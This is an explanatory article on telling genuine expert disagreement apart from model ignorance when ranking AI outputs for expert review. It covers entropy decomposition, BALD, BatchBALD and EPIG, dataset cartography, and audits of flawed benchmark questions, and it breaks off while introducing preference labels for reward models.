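# Separating genuine ambiguity from model ignorance when choosing AI outputs for expert review

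## Two reasons a model can be unsure about an output

Developers of AI models pay qualified people to check what the models produce, but there is far more output than these experts have time to read. Developers often have a second language model, an AI judge, grade everything, and send experts only the outputs it is least certain about. The judge may be uncertain for two reasons. It may lack knowledge that an expert could supply, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. Or the experts may themselves disagree about the output, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, and asking one more of them then settles little.

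Suppose an AI model writes a proof for an olympiad problem, and one step applies a lemma without showing that the lemma's conditions hold. An AI judge grades the step twenty times and returns "valid" ten times and "invalid" the other ten. Any specialist can look up the lemma and say which verdict is right.

Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer goes through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on individual taste. When asked which answer is better, the judge again splits ten to ten. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes this pair from a dataset in which several people compared each pair of answers, and they also disagreed about this one. A jeweller's expertise can't determine how long an answer a reader wants.

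One expert label would remove nearly all the doubt about the lemma, but experts would still be divided over the necklace after a hundred labels. The judge's output looks the same in both cases under any of the usual methods of measuring its uncertainty. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes two: take the probabilities the judge assigns to the words of its verdict, or query it repeatedly and count how often the verdicts match.

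Both examples have real counterparts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors such as unjustified lemmas in solutions to the 2025 US olympiad, and two experts graded 48 of the resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The experts' agreement score was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and 85% of their grades were within a point of each other. AI judges scored at most 0.53 against the human grades when they saw only the problem and the solution. Under ordinary prompting, they stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and other results from the time were more favorable to AI judges. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) cites judges that match experts when they have reference solutions and marking schemes,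 and finds that cheap models do about as well as expensive ones if the grade is just pass or fail. Specialists are hardest to replace in new mathematics, because it has no reference solutions.

Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets of human preferences and found that people disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of the disagreements they analysed.

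### Who reviews AI outputs, and why so few reach an expert

Reward models created much of the early demand for human labels. A reward model learns from human preferences to score another model's outputs, and developers then train that other model to score well. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people were the only source of reliable feedback for this purpose until AI models could produce cheaper substitutes. The Manning edition of the book gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the opposite.

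AI judges need people to correct their bias because repeating a call doesn't remove a consistent error. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges with human experts on university-level proofs. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of the proofs while the experts passed 67.7%, a difference that rerunning the judge would not have revealed.

The other large use is evaluation, where developers need a standard for judging whether a model is good enough for patients or clients. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, as in detecting toxic language, both training and evaluation should use data that represent those users' preferences.

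Expert review is expensive. Recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). For *QEDBENCH*, 48 evaluators spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,300 proofs, or some 45 minutes per proof, and the organisers needed mathematicians who publish in each problem's field.

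Output grows much faster than that. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the release, that human attention is finite and cannot keep up. This point holds whether or not they are right about the mathematics. The gap is wider in medicine. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, according to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. HealthBench, a large test of medical answers from AI models, has physicians' verdicts on 29,511 cases in total.

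### Items, pools and label distributions

An *item* is a model output to label, or a pair of outputs to compare, together with its prompt. The *expert pool* is the group of qualified people whose judgement the labels should represent. For the lemma, that might be everyone who publishes in the relevant branch of mathematics. The *label distribution* of an item is the share of the pool that would give it each possible label, for instance 95% "valid" and 5% "invalid".

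Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, defines the pool's label distribution as the weighted average of each annotator's personal distribution over the labels. Annotators have personal distributions because the same person may answer differently on another day. Allowing for such changes is sensible, given a finding cited in Xu and Jurgens's (2026) survey, *Beyond Consensus*, that annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

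A team can't observe the label distribution directly, only a few labels drawn from it. The median case in HealthBench has two. If a pool of labelers splits 80 to 20, two drawn at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so two matching labels are weak evidence that the whole pool agrees.

The last term is the *acquisition score*, the number a team uses to rank its unlabelled items. Experts label the highest-scoring items, and the rest go unread or stay with the AI judge.

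### Entropy and its two parts

The usual measure of how unsure a prediction is, and hence the usual acquisition score, is entropy. For each possible label, multiply its probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the results and change the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

With two labels, a 50/50 prediction has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, since each label contributes 0.5 × 1. A 90/10 prediction has 0.47 bits (0.14 from the likely label and 0.33 from the unlikely one), and a certain prediction has 0 bits.

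Entropy depends only on the probabilities, and identical probabilities can have very different origins. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this by comparing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put both at 50/50, but they can look the word up in a dictionary, while no book will help them predict the coin toss.

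For expert review, the place of the coin goes to the pool. *Aleatoric uncertainty*, or ambiguity, is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the pool's label distribution exactly. *Epistemic uncertainty*, or ignorance, is uncertainty about what that distribution is, and suitable labels can reduce it. *Total uncertainty* is the spread of the predicted labels with both kinds mixed together. When entropy is the measure, Lail shows that the parts add up exactly:

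total uncertainty = aleatoric uncertainty + epistemic uncertainty

The calculation uses the label distributions the pool might have, weighted by their probabilities. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the weighted average distribution, and the aleatoric part is the weighted average of the individual entropies. The epistemic part, also known as mutual information, is the total minus the aleatoric part.

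Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% between judges in mathematics competitions graded pass or fail, which is roughly what a pool split 95 to 5 would produce. Suppose the pool is split 95 to 5 on the lemma, and the AI judge assigns equal probability to each direction. The average prediction is 50/50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. But each of the two possible pools has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and the remaining 0.71 bits are ignorance. The table compares the lemma with the necklace, assuming the pool is known to split evenly on the necklace, and with an invented intermediate case.

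| Item | What the pool might look like | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof step | 95/5 for "valid" or 95/5 for "invalid", at even odds | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Borderline medical answer | 80/20 for "acceptable" or 80/20 against, at even odds | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Short or long necklace answer | 50/50 for certain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

These definitions tie both kinds of uncertainty to a particular pool of labellers, so the uncertainty that counts as irreducible can change when the labellers change. Other authors define the two kinds differently, and *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) collects definitions that contradict one another.

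### Four causes of a split vote

An AI judge can give split verdicts on an item that people agree about. Even when people split as well, the item may not be ambiguous and more labels may still help, because people disagree for several reasons, some of which can be fixed. Researchers have classified these reasons in various ways, but four are useful to distinguish when deciding where to send experts.

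**Careless labelling** happens when somebody misreads the item, gets tired or clicks the wrong button. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, a study of offensive tweets, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) give the example of a harmless line about art that an annotator had marked as offensive. More labels fix this if the slips are independent. If each labeller slips on one item in ten, a majority of three is wrong on fewer than three in a hundred. Labellers can also disagree because some catch a factual error in a model's answer and others miss it. Such errors played a part in 14% and 24% of the disagreements in the two datasets of Zhang and colleagues. For these errors, a label from someone who knows the subject is more useful than several from people who do not.

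**Missing information.** A user tells a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes such a server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Which is better depends on what the user had in mind, and the labellers could not ask. More labels under the same conditions would only add more guesses, so it helps to supply the missing fact and then collect new labels from people who have it. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording. Prompts whose only uncertainty was real medical ambiguity showed no such increase. The effect of missing context is well supported, but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the context would leave most of the disagreement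 unexplained.

**Unclear instructions.** If raters are told to choose the "better" answer but not whether length matters, one will mark down padding that another rewards as thoroughness. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which deals with toxic comments online, treats unclear task descriptions as a separate cause of disagreement from the raters and the text. Extra labels reproduce the confusion, so the remedy is to rewrite the instructions and label again. However, instructions can secure agreement by being too strict. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were, with rules strict enough to produce high agreement. Those rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would have agreed with.

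**Real differences of judgement or taste** can lead competent people to disagree even when they have the same facts and clear instructions, as they do over the necklace. Only this cause makes an item *contested*, meaning that members of the pool still disagree when they have the relevant information. More labels won't resolve the disagreement, but they can give a more precise estimate of how the pool divides. For an even split, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten labels and 5 with a hundred. Whether that precision is worth an expert's time depends on what the labels are for.

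Sandri and colleagues had a linguist assign a main cause to the disagreement among crowd workers on each of 2,574 tweets. The linguist attributed 1,699 to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguous language, 360 to missing information and only 12 to sloppy labelling. These proportions can't be assumed to hold for expert review, because the tweets concerned the pandemic, a US election and Black Lives Matter, and the dataset's makers had already screened out poor workers. That screening probably explains why so few disagreements came from sloppy labelling. A second linguist who re-examined 200 of the tweets agreed with the first only moderately (a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause of disagreement, so even a careful reader who can see the votes often cannot give a single reason for a split.

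A team choosing what to send for review is worse off than that linguist because it usually has few votes or none. It has the judge's verdicts, perhaps some labels on other items, and an expert who can grade one or two proofs in an hour. The team must decide which items should get that hour. An acquisition score that measures only how evenly the judge is split gives the lemma and the necklace the same priority.

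## How uncertainty rankings fill the review queue with contested items

An entropy ranking is most useful when a model is new to a task, because much of the model's uncertainty is then about items that experts agree on. Training on labels reduces the model's ignorance but not the experts' disagreement, so the ranking becomes less useful as contested items make up more of the remaining uncertainty.

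The proof step, the borderline medical answer and the necklace start out tied on total uncertainty. If labels on similar items then teach the model exactly how the pool divides on each one, only aleatoric uncertainty remains, and the necklace ranks first and the proof step last. Yet at the start, a label on the proof step could have taught the model the most, and a label on the necklace the least.

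Contested items also come to dominate a whole queue. Imagine 1,200 outputs tied at the top of an uncertainty ranking, of which 1,000 have an answer that experts agree on and 200 are contested. Experts label 60 random outputs each round, and the model learns enough from the labels to settle half of the remaining agreed items. Contested items make up 17% of the first batch, 29% of the second, then 44%, 62% and 76%. The number of contested items falls too, but agreed items leave the queue much faster. New outputs don't restore the original mix, because as the model improves, fewer of them fall into gaps in its knowledge.

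Other items can stay at the top of the ranking too. Some lack a fact that anyone would need to answer them, and some require an ability that the model lacks and won't gain from a few more labels. Wrong labels can also keep a model uncertain if they contradict correct labels on similar items.

### Experiments with hard-to-learn items

*Active learning* uses a model's state to choose what to label next. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. The study used five models and four labelled datasets, hiding the labels and revealing only those for the questions each method selected. The methods generally did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse. On one dataset, a model that started with 200,000 labelled questions gained only two points of accuracy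 from the other 200,000.

To find out why, the researchers drew a dataset map, a plot of how a model's predictions develop during training. Zhang and Plank (2021), in *Cartography Active Learning*, give the formulas. The model goes through the training data E times, and pₑ is the probability it assigns to an item's recorded label after pass e:

confidence = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability = √[(1/E) Σ (pₑ − confidence)²]

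Confidence is the average probability of the recorded label, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. An item with low confidence and low variability is *hard to learn*, because the model gets it wrong throughout training.

Such items made up 25–30% of the pool. The selection methods took many of the hardest ones early, those with confidence below 0.25, and moved on to easier questions only as those ran low. Karamcheti and colleagues read 100 hard-to-learn questions from each of two datasets and found that all of them belonged to recognisable groups, which they call collective outliers. Some questions required the model to read text in the picture, and others needed outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Some were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects, but labelling errors were rare.

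The researchers then removed the items with the lowest product of confidence and variability and ran the selection again. With half the pool removed, the methods needed a half to a third as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing a quarter of the pool helped less, and removing a tenth helped least.

This is good evidence that hard items caused the failure, but it doesn't show how many of them were contested. A person can read the word on a car at once, and so can current models, but questions about a crowded shelf are as unclear as they were in 2021. The removal also discarded many items that weren't hard to learn. Hard-to-learn items were at most 30% of the pool, so the others made up at least two-fifths of the discarded half. Some of these were probably very easy, since an item that the model learns immediately has low variability and can also have a low product.

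Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, tracked which items the methods chose as labels accumulated. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The team started with 500 labels and added 500 in each of seven rounds, drawing from a pool of 60,000 items. The two uncertainty-based methods favoured easy items at first, then shifted towards hard ones, as the mechanism predicts. The visual methods chose hard items from the start, perhaps because those models usually began with far more labels and so were already past the early stage.

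Many of the hardest items in two of the three datasets had a wrong label or no clear answer. In one such item, the first sentence describes a skier "on the edge of a ramp made of metal bars", and the second reads "The skier was on the edge of the ramp." The item is labeled as if the second sentence did not follow from the first. In the third dataset, the hardest items more often had correct labels but required difficult reasoning, for instance about dates in a long passage.

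When Snijders and colleagues removed the quarter of the pool with the lowest products, the uncertainty-based methods mostly matched or beat random selection, but the gains were small. On one test, the entropy method rose from 75.6% to 77.8% while random selection stayed near 74%, and repeated runs of the entropy method varied by about two points. In a separate test, a model trained on 4,000 easy and medium items scored 86% on the simplest dataset, while one trained on 4,000 of the hardest items scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three labels. On the most difficult dataset, however, replacing easy items with hard ones raised accuracy from 36.9% to 39.1%, as long as the very hardest were excluded. Discarding every difficult item would therefore remove some useful ones.

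Dataset maps need labels, so a team can't map outputs that no one has labelled yet. In *Smart Cuts*, Lan, Menzies and Xu (2025) got around this in a study of models that look for security flaws in code. They mapped one half of a labelled dataset and used its hard-to-learn examples to screen the other half. In each round, the selection method picked 125 pieces of code, and the researchers dropped the 25 most similar to the known hard examples and trained the model on the other 100. Averaged over ten rounds, this raised the model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, by 8% with an uncertainty-based method and by 33% with one that picks varied examples. With other models and datasets, the improvement over ordinary active learning was statistically significant in four of eight comparisons.

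Lan and colleagues also tried deleting 207 hard-to-learn examples, about 2% of the training data, and F1 rose from 0.485 to 0.588. But deleting 207 random examples raised it to 0.536, so about half of the gain did not depend on which examples were deleted. The researchers also tried deleting several sets, and this one gave the best result.

About four-fifths of these hard examples were labeled "not vulnerable". The dataset's makers had applied that label to code with no reported flaw, some of which may contain undiscovered flaws. If so, those examples were hard for the model because their labels were wrong, and a security expert could correct them. Filtering them out might help a model train, but it would keep them from the people best able to fix them.

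Uncertain items don't always spoil the ranking. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, trained models on three tabular datasets and corrupted up to 30% of the labels, in some runs concentrating the errors on difficult items. Uncertainty sampling had beaten random selection by one to two points with clean labels, and its average advantage never fell below zero. But Uy limited the noise to keep the correct label the more likely one, so none of these items was as evenly split as the necklace.

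### Two meanings of "ambiguous"

Users of dataset maps have their own meaning for "ambiguous", which is that an item has high variability because the model's predictions on it vary widely during training. These items are often worth labelling. Zhang and Plank cite earlier work in which training on them gave the best performance, and their own method selects items on the border between ambiguous and hard to learn. That method matched or beat the usual ones at sorting news articles and questions by topic, with its clearest advantage in the early rounds.

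A prediction that swings during training doesn't show that people disagree about the item. Suppose annotators split 80 to 20 on an item, and the model learns this split early and keeps predicting it. Its confidence in the recorded label is 0.8 if that label came from the majority, which makes the item look easy, and 0.2 if it came from the minority, which makes the item look hard to learn. Variability is near zero in both cases, so a contested item may fall outside the "ambiguous" region. Real models may instead memorise a label or waver over it. Still, a team that excluded "ambiguous" items to avoid contested ones could lose some of its most instructive examples and keep many contested ones.

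### Benchmarks made of questions that models fail

Some benchmarks select for difficulty even more strongly than an uncertainty ranking does, because their makers keep only the questions that models get wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a faulty answer key, and models correctly answer 90% of the sound ones. The makers would keep the 5% with faulty keys and the 9.5% that are sound but hard, so about a third of the benchmark would be faulty. If they used weaker models that correctly answered only half the sound questions, the faulty share would be under a tenth.

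Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, was built this way. In the paper of the same name, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that contributors made over 70,000 attempts and that the models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human review. Reviewers did not have to fully verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, then checked the chemistry and biology questions against published research. About 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but chemists expect oganesson to be a solid, and only a handful of its atoms have ever existed. Phan and colleagues ran their own check and found expert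 disagreement on 15.4% of questions across the whole exam and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from how many objections it takes to call a question disputed.

A larger re-examination suggests that many of the bad questions were mistaken rather than disputed. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the corrected questions had faults only in the explanation, and the uncertain group includes questions outside the reviewers' expertise as well as unresolved disagreements between experts. When an answer needed correcting, it was usually just wrong. On questions with a corrected problem or answer, models' accuracy rose by 30 to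 40 points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. Some of that rise may be circular, because the reviewers consulted AI models' answers while making corrections.

The models had often been confident on these flawed questions. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 points to 28 after the corrections. A confident model has low entropy, so an uncertainty ranking would place many of these questions near the bottom. It would also rank the skier example low, because the model rejected the recorded label with 98% confidence. Ranking by uncertainty is more likely to find unclear questions than the wrong answer keys that ranking by failure finds. A team that reviews only uncertain outputs can therefore fill its queue with disputed items and miss errors that an expert would correct in minutes.

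Audits of programming benchmarks found similar faults, including in one benchmark that experts had already screened. Three engineers had checked each of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests and unclear wording. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% the tests required a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked for features the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other problems. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name a programmer would have had to guess.

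These faults affect about 16% of the full benchmark even if the other 362 problems are sound. OpenAI did not audit those problems, and a model passing a problem doesn't prove that the problem is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen details of the solutions in training.

OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel with five engineers per task judged 249 broken. A task counted as underspecified only if the missing requirement could not reasonably be inferred. The agents could search the surrounding code, which often showed what a vague description meant. A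 reviewer without access to the code could not have told which descriptions were merely vague and which were impossible to follow.

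## Scoring items by how much a label would teach the model

An entropy ranking can't separate the lemma from the necklace because it uses only one prediction per item. Training the AI judge twice can help, because the two versions may give confident but opposite verdicts on the lemma while both put the necklace at even odds. Opposite verdicts suggest that the training data left open a question that a label could settle.

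The best-known score built on this idea is BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. BALD measures the epistemic part of total uncertainty, but it uses a set of plausible models instead of the label distributions the pool might have.

### Deriving the score

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. Many settings of θ may fit the labelled data D about equally well, and Bayesian statistics assigns each a probability. The entropy of those probabilities, H[θ | D], measures the remaining uncertainty about the parameters. The most useful item x is the one whose label y should reduce this entropy the most:

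score(x) = H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | y, x, D]

E_y is an average over the labels an expert might give, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

This formula is impractical for a large network. Nobody can compute the entropy of billions of parameters exactly, and the second term requires training the model again for every item and every possible label. With 10,000 outputs and two labels, this would take 20,000 training runs before an expert reviewed the first output.

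Houlsby and colleagues avoid both problems by using a symmetry. The expected drop in uncertainty about θ from learning y is the mutual information between the two, and mutual information is the same in both directions. Leaving out x and D, and writing H[θ | y] and H[y | θ] for averages:

H[θ] − H[θ | y] = H[θ] + H[y] − H[θ, y] = H[y] − H[y | θ]

So a label tells us as much about the parameters as the parameters would tell us about the label. That gives the usable form:

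BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

The first term is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of their individual predictions. Both are calculated over only the few labels an expert could give. The team trains its models once per round.

The table works through three items with two equally plausible models.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
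|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necklace | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Lemma | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Step that both models accept | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

Working in the other direction gives the same answer for the lemma. Before the label arrives, the two models are equally probable, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the expert answers "valid", Bayes' rule raises the probability of model A to 0.9 and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. Any label on the necklace would leave the models equally probable.

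A team with only model A would rank these items in the wrong order. Model A's entropy is 0.47 bits on the lemma and 1 bit on the necklace, so the team would send the necklace to the expert. Mukhoti (2023) proves a general version of this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. If two items have similar total entropy but one has clearly higher mutual information, at least one model in the set must have lower entropy on that item than on the other. A single model's entropy can therefore be low on the items where a label would help most.

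Entropy alone is enough when every item is equally noisy, because the second term of BALD is then constant and subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. Ranking by entropy therefore amounts to assuming that experts disagree equally about every item.

### Where the plausible models come from

Twenty calls to one judge all use the same parameters, so the verdicts only give a better estimate of a single prediction, not predictions from twenty different models. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of ways to obtain different models from one large model. BALD needs access to the parameters, so a team that can only send prompts to a commercial judge can't compute the score for that judge, though it could for a smaller model of its own.

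Most of these methods vary only a *low-rank adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, which together hold about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Samplawski and colleagues compared several methods on open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each method that relied on sampling, they drew ten versions of the adapter.

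| Method | How it produces different models | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Trains ten adapters from different random starts | Ten times the training and storage, ten passes per item |
| Dropout | Trains one adapter, then switches off a random tenth of its inputs on each pass | Ten passes per item |
| Variational adapter | Learns an average and a spread for adapter weights, then samples from them | Extra parameters during training, ten passes per item |
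| Added noise | Adds as much random noise to a trained adapter as accuracy on a test set allows | A search for the noise level, ten passes per item |
| Laplace | Fits a bell curve around one trained adapter | Far more memory, especially with large models |

The sampling methods were all much slower than a single adapter because each of the ten passes runs the whole network. None was significantly faster than the others. They needed no extra peak memory because the passes ran one after another. Typical training runs took 5 to 20 minutes. Ten passes are minor compared with 45 minutes of a mathematician's time, but the computation adds up if a team scores millions of outputs to choose a few hundred.

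It takes less compute to run the network once and vary only its last layer, as Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) do in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*. Ten such layers for a judge with 4,096 internal features and two verdicts would have about 82,000 parameters. Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2026) show in *BALD-SAM* that a small add-on can also work with a frozen foundation model. Their system outlines objects in images and uses BALD to decide where the next click should go. It was one of the two most accurate strategies in 13 of 16 image categories.

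### Choosing a whole batch

Experts usually receive items in batches, because retraining the model after every label would keep them waiting. A batch of the ten items with the highest BALD scores can consist of ten near-identical questions.

Suppose two proofs both depend on the disputed lemma, and models A and B make the same predictions for each. Each proof scores 0.53 bits, which adds up to 1.06. But there was only 1 bit of uncertainty about which model is right, so the pair can't be worth that much. The correct calculation applies BALD to both labels together:

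BALD(x₁, x₂) = H[y₁, y₂ | D] − E_θ H[y₁, y₂ | θ]

The averaged prediction gives each matching pair of labels a probability of 0.41 and each mismatched pair 0.09, so its entropy is 1.68 bits. Subtracting the models' own 0.94 bits leaves a score of 0.74 bits for the pair. The second proof therefore adds only 0.21 bits, and an unrelated item with a score of 0.3 would be a better use of the expert's time.

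*BatchBALD* (2019) builds batches from this joint score. In its tests on handwritten digits, ordinary BALD got substantially worse as batches grew from 1 image to 40. BatchBALD with batches of ten did nearly as well as choosing one image at a time. In another experiment, BatchBALD consistently beat random selection, which ordinary BALD could not do. Repetition is probably common in AI outputs, since a model with a gap in its knowledge makes the same mistake in many answers.

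### Aiming at the predictions that matter

BALD scores an item by how much its label would reveal about the parameters, even if that information makes no difference to the team's task. For example, a pool of scraped outputs might contain poems in a rare metre, and the models might disagree widely on how to grade them. Those poems would score highly even if no user ever asks for one.

EPIG, or expected predictive information gain, measures what the label would reveal about other labels. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) put the two scores side by side in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*. Both are expected drops in entropy, but BALD's concerns the parameters and EPIG's concerns the prediction for an input the model will face in use. With x* for such an input and y* for its label:

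EPIG(x) = E_x* [ H[y] + H[y*] − H[y, y*] ]

This is 1 + 1 − 1.68 = 0.32 bits for two proofs that share the lemma, and zero for a target on which both models already make the same prediction. A team could use a random sample of real user prompts as its targets, so that labels that help with common requests score highest.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) compared EPIG with BALD on three pools of handwritten digits. EPIG did better on all three, most clearly on the pool designed to imitate web-scraped data, much of which is of little use for the task.

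Both scores also treat any improvement in the accuracy of the probabilities as valuable. If one model gives a proof step a 90% chance of being valid and another gives it 60%, BALD is 0.09 bits, even though both models would call the step valid. A measure based on the error rate would give zero. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), an epistemic measure of that type consistently beat the alternatives at active learning. Huang and colleagues go further and derive a score from the weights a team assigns to different errors. In medicine, for instance, approving a dangerous answer could count for more than rejecting a safe one. Matching the score to these weights reduced the resulting losses in their experiments.

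### Tests with ambiguous data

The clearest test of whether BALD avoids ambiguous items uses MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, most of them easy to read. In the preprint of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) added Ambiguous-MNIST, artificial digits that each have several plausible readings. The 2023 version describes a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The networks started with 20 clean labelled digits. The researchers added the five highest-scoring images in each round until there were 300, and measured accuracy on ordinary digits. With random selection, only four or five of the 280 added images would have been clean.

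When the researchers ranked images by one network's entropy, accuracy never rose above about 50%. It reached 70% with 240 labels when they ranked images by feature density, which measures how much an image resembles the training data in the network's internal representation. Like BALD, this method targets the model's ignorance. BALD with an ensemble of three networks also clearly outperformed the methods that mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Steger and colleagues repeated the test with their last-layer ensembles, which did about as well as full ensembles.

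The advantage is much smaller when few items are ambiguous. On clean digits alone, reaching 90% accuracy took 245 labels with one network's entropy, 185 with an ensemble's entropy and 155 with the same ensemble's BALD score. Using an ensemble therefore saved 60 labels, and subtracting the second term saved another 30, or 16%. *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning* (2022) found even less difference on common image datasets. Averaged over the labelling run, BALD and entropy were within about a point of each other in accuracy on four datasets, and entropy was three points ahead on the fifth, a set of chest X-rays.

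Queues for expert review probably fall between these extremes. Physicians agreed on most HealthBench cases, although ranking cases by uncertainty would raise the share of contested ones. The task is also easier with digits than with text, because a network can learn from examples what a cross between a 4 and a 9 looks like.

Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019) tested the same principle on tabular data in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, using a score based on likelihoods. For a given label, each possible model is rated on how well it fits the data compared with the best model, and on how strongly it favours that label. The lower of these two ratings is kept for each model, and the label's support is the highest value kept across all models. Epistemic uncertainty is the lower of the two labels' support values.

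This score can be worked out by hand for a classifier that predicts from an item's labelled neighbours. With one neighbour of each label, epistemic uncertainty is 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls to 0.41 with five of each and 0.18 with fifty of each. The prediction is 50/50 in all three cases, so entropy stays at 1 bit even as evidence accumulates that the split is real.

The experiments used eight public datasets of 197 to 1,372 items. With the neighbour-based classifier, ranking by epistemic uncertainty gave the best accuracy and ranking by aleatoric uncertainty gave the worst. Ordinary uncertainty sampling and random selection fell in between. Decision trees gave similar results. The gains from epistemic ranking over ordinary uncertainty sampling were modest but consistent. With logistic regression, the two methods were about equal, probably because such a simple model soon has little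 left to learn.

Repeatedly labelling contested items can also damage predictions about other items. Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) give an example in *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning*, using a naive Bayes classifier and four kinds of item. Entropy sampling keeps choosing the kind whose labels split 40 to 60, and the classifier starts treating that split as typical of all the data. Its estimate for another kind, whose true split is 63 to 37, drifts to about 45 to 55, so it predicts the wrong label. Naive Bayes is unusually vulnerable to this because it estimates overall label frequencies from the labelled items it is given.

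### Preference labels and language models

Researchers have begun to use these scores to choose which pairs of outputs people should compare when training a reward model. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

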